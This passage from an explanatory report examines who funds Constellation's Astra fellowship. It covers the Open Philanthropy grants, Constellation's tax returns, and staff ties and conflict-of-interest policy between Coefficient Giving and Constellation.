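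Open Philanthropy paid the Astra grant to AI Safety Support (AISS), a separate non-profit, rather than to Constellation. It described Astra as a research project of two to three months with an experienced advisor, which fits the 12-week first round. It probably made the award in late 2023 or early 2024, in time for the fellows who arrived in January. It updated the amount in July 2024, three months after the round ended, but did not give the earlier figure.

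Constellation's own tax exemption dates only from January 2024, so the grant may have gone to AISS because Constellation wanted an established charity to handle the money. AISS already had a similar role with the MATS programme. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)* records $732,631 for AISS to support that winter's programme, which ran at about the same time as Astra.

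### What did the first round cost per fellow?

Dividing $617,000 by the planned 20 fellows gives $30,850 each, or roughly $11,000 a month over 12 weeks.

This is only a rough guide. The grant would come to about $41,000 per fellow with 15 fellows, or about $25,000 with 25. Open Philanthropy did not say which costs the grant covered, so another source could have paid for fellows' housing or travel. AISS may have kept part of the grant for administration. The office and Constellation's staff probably had separate funding, in which case the full cost of hosting a fellow was higher.

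The figure is an even worse guide to the later rounds. At the third round's rate, stipends for 20 fellows would cost $840,000 before compute, more than a $617,000 grant would cover.

### What does "recommended" mean?

Open Philanthropy "recommended" all these grants, which is different from paying them. Its staff investigate a possible grant and decide whether to support it. According to Coefficient Giving, the organisation then sends a formal recommendation to a body that can pay, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the Good Ventures Foundation or the organisation's own grantmaking charity. That body does the legal checks and makes the final decision.

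Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy said on its 2025 *Governance* page that the couple accounted for most of its grantmaking and covered its running costs. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that she and Moskovitz had decided against hiring staff for Good Ventures. They worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on a separate project that could also advise other donors. This project eventually became Coefficient Giving.

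Good Ventures probably paid at least the two 2024 awards to Constellation. It has its own entries for the general support and, in *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*, for the $16.75 million. Both entries also list Open Philanthropy as the recommender, but neither explicitly identifies the payer. Open Philanthropy's staff chose Constellation, so they matter more than the payer in explaining why it got the money.

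### Why $22.95 million is not Astra's budget

The three awards to Constellation total $22.95 million, but nobody outside the organisation can tell how much of this went to Astra. The first $3 million paid for an office that many organisations shared, and Constellation could spend the $3.2 million in general support on almost anything.

The $16.75 million award is the most likely to have reached Astra, since Open Philanthropy included "field-building activities such as residencies and fellowship programs" among the award's purposes. But Constellation also had other programmes and running costs to pay for. Open Philanthropy made the award two months after the first Astra round ended and a year and a half before the second.

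Some of this money must have helped Astra indirectly, because fellows use the office and rely on Constellation's staff. A full budget for the fellowship would include a share of the rent, meals and research managers' salaries. Constellation has not published how it divides these costs between its programmes.

### Constellation's tax returns

US non-profits report their income, spending, officers and directors each year on Form 990. Three databases give figures for Constellation's first two years. Cause IQ has the fullest account of 2023, and the 2024 figures come from Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc* and Holdings' *Constellation Institute, Inc*.

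| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5,958,891 | $12.6 million (Lucido Data) or $13.1 million (Holdings) |
| Income from services, included in revenue | $1,062,306 | Not given |
| Spending | $2,812,000 | Not given |
| Assets at the end of the year | $4,480,818 | $18.3 million |

Most of the 2023 revenue was $4,341,360 that Redwood transferred when Constellation became a separate organisation. The transfer consisted of a grant Redwood had received for Constellation's use and other programme assets. That grant may well have been Open Philanthropy's $3 million for the office, so adding the transfer to the $22.95 million could count the same money twice.

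Services brought in another 18% of revenue. Cause IQ does not describe them, but Constellation ran a shared office, so most of this income probably came from fees paid by the organisations and people who used the office. It gave Constellation some independence from donors, though it covered well under half of the year's spending.

The two figures for 2024 revenue may both come from official data. Holdings shows no Form 990 for Constellation, so it may have used the tax authority's summary register. That register lists gross income before certain costs are subtracted, which can be higher than the revenue on the return. Lucido Data says it takes its figures from the returns, so $12.6 million is the better guess. But Lucido Data wrongly shows $0 in spending for both years, although Constellation spent $2.8 million in 2023.

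Both revenue figures are lower than the $16.75 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in June 2024 alone, so Constellation must have counted some of the money as income in another year or received some of it later. Its assets also grew by about $13.8 million during 2024, more than its total revenue, despite spending on staff and an office. This is probably because its liabilities grew too. A non-profit may have to treat a grant as a liability until it meets the funder's conditions, and a long office lease adds to both assets and liabilities.

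Constellation may therefore have started 2025 with grant money still to spend, some of which could have paid for the second Astra round. But the $18.3 million is not a cash balance, and the databases do not show how much of it was available for programmes.

The returns also cover spending that has little to do with fellows. For 2024, Lucido Data lists total pay of about $283,000 for James Bregan and $280,000 for Nathaniel Thomas. Thomas co-founded Redwood Research, and its *Nate Thomas* page describes him as both chair of Redwood's board and chief executive of Constellation. Constellation now has an interim chief executive, Nicole Ross.

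Cause IQ also recorded Constellation's California charity registration as "delinquent" in February 2025. According to the state's listing, Constellation was not allowed to operate or raise money for charitable purposes. Charities usually get this status because of a late or missing filing or fee. The record is nearly two years old, so Constellation may have since resolved the problem.

### Who paid for the second and third rounds?

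No public grant record mentions either round. Coefficient Giving does not publish all its grants, so it may still have funded them. It is the most likely source, because the June 2024 award covered fellowships and Constellation has no other publicly known donor on that scale. This is an inference from the earlier grants, and Constellation could have found new donors since.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is another major funder of AI safety. Constellation does not appear in the fund's list of grants for the second half of 2023, when it was preparing the first Astra round, though the list includes $885,000 for MATS (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The list covers only one round of grants, and the fund said it might add others later.

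Constellation also accepts public donations through Every.org, but it would take many small gifts to cover the roughly $40,000 that the programme pays each fellow.

Anthropic and OpenAI may contribute indirectly. They presumably pay Constellation for its work on their own fellowships, and those fees would help it keep a larger team of research managers, which would also benefit Astra fellows. There is no public evidence that either company pays Astra's stipends.

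Future tax returns may settle some of this. Constellation filed its 2023 return in mid-November 2024. On the same schedule, its return for 2026, when both later rounds began, would arrive in November 2027. The public version of a Form 990 normally leaves out donors' names but shows the total paid in grants to individuals. If Constellation treats stipends as grants, the return may show roughly how many fellows it pays and how much they cost. Good Ventures has to list the recipients of its grants, so its returns would show any payment it made directly to Constellation.

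### How close are Coefficient Giving and Constellation?

Coefficient Giving employs 13 of the 34 strategy and governance mentors whom Constellation lists, and the next largest group, from the Safe AI Forum, has five. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, filed its largest award to Constellation, $16.75 million, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", its programme for getting more people and organisations to work on such risks. At least two of the 13 mentors have worked on the team responsible for that award. Asya Bergal was on the team in 2025, and Abbey Chaver is an associate programme officer there, according to Coefficient Giving's *Abbey Chaver*. Chaver joined in September 2025, over a year after the award, so she had no part in it. It is not public whether Bergal did.

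The two organisations have also shared space and staff. Open Philanthropy disclosed in *Constellation — Coworking Space* that some of its employees worked from the office its $3 million was supporting. Constellation says its interim chief executive, Ross, previously worked at Coefficient Giving.

Lucido Data lists Eli Rose as an unpaid officer or director of Constellation for 2023 and 2024. Someone with the same name led the capacity-building team, but his biography in Coefficient Giving's *Eli Rose* does not mention Constellation. They may or may not be the same person.

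Grantmakers can be good mentors because they read proposals from across the field and have to compare problems, which is close to what Constellation wants strategy fellows to learn. They also know which organisations need staff and which ideas nobody is working on. A fellow who hopes to start an organisation gets regular advice from someone who understands what funders look for. A funder whose staff spend time with fellows can also see for itself whether the programme works.

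The same closeness makes it harder for the funder to judge Constellation impartially. A mentor who enjoyed the programme and wants it to continue may speak well of it to colleagues deciding on its next grant. Fellows may also avoid research that criticises Coefficient Giving's strategy if they expect to apply there for a job or a grant. Most of the strategy mentors work elsewhere, so fellows can find other views. But if Constellation gets most of its money from one funder, it would find it hard to resist that funder's ideas about which research matters, even if nobody applied pressure.

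### The funder's rules on conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says that many of the funder's staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and that these ties give staff useful context but can also create conflicts. Anyone who investigates or recommends grants has to keep a list of relevant relationships, including close friends, former employers and people they have mentored, and update it at least once a year. The legal team recommends how to handle any conflict. The investigator may have to tell the people approving the grant about the conflict, hand the assessment to an independent reviewer or withdraw completely.

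These rules would cover an Astra mentor whose former fellow applied for a grant. They would probably also cover a mentor who had to assess Constellation, since staff must disclose any other interest that could cause a conflict. The policy allows staff to join the boards of grantees under certain conditions, but generally discourages it and suggests that they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. The version Open Philanthropy published in 2025 had no section on non-profit boards.

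The rules address the bias of individual staff, but Constellation would depend on the funder just as much if the grant investigator were impartial. Outsiders also cannot check how well the rules work. Open Philanthropy argued in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that it would miss some of its best opportunities if it refused every grant involving a personal connection. It used to publish such connections alongside its grants, but largely stopped in August 2017, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. The people who approved Constellation's grants may have known about every tie described here, but the public notices mention only the shared office.
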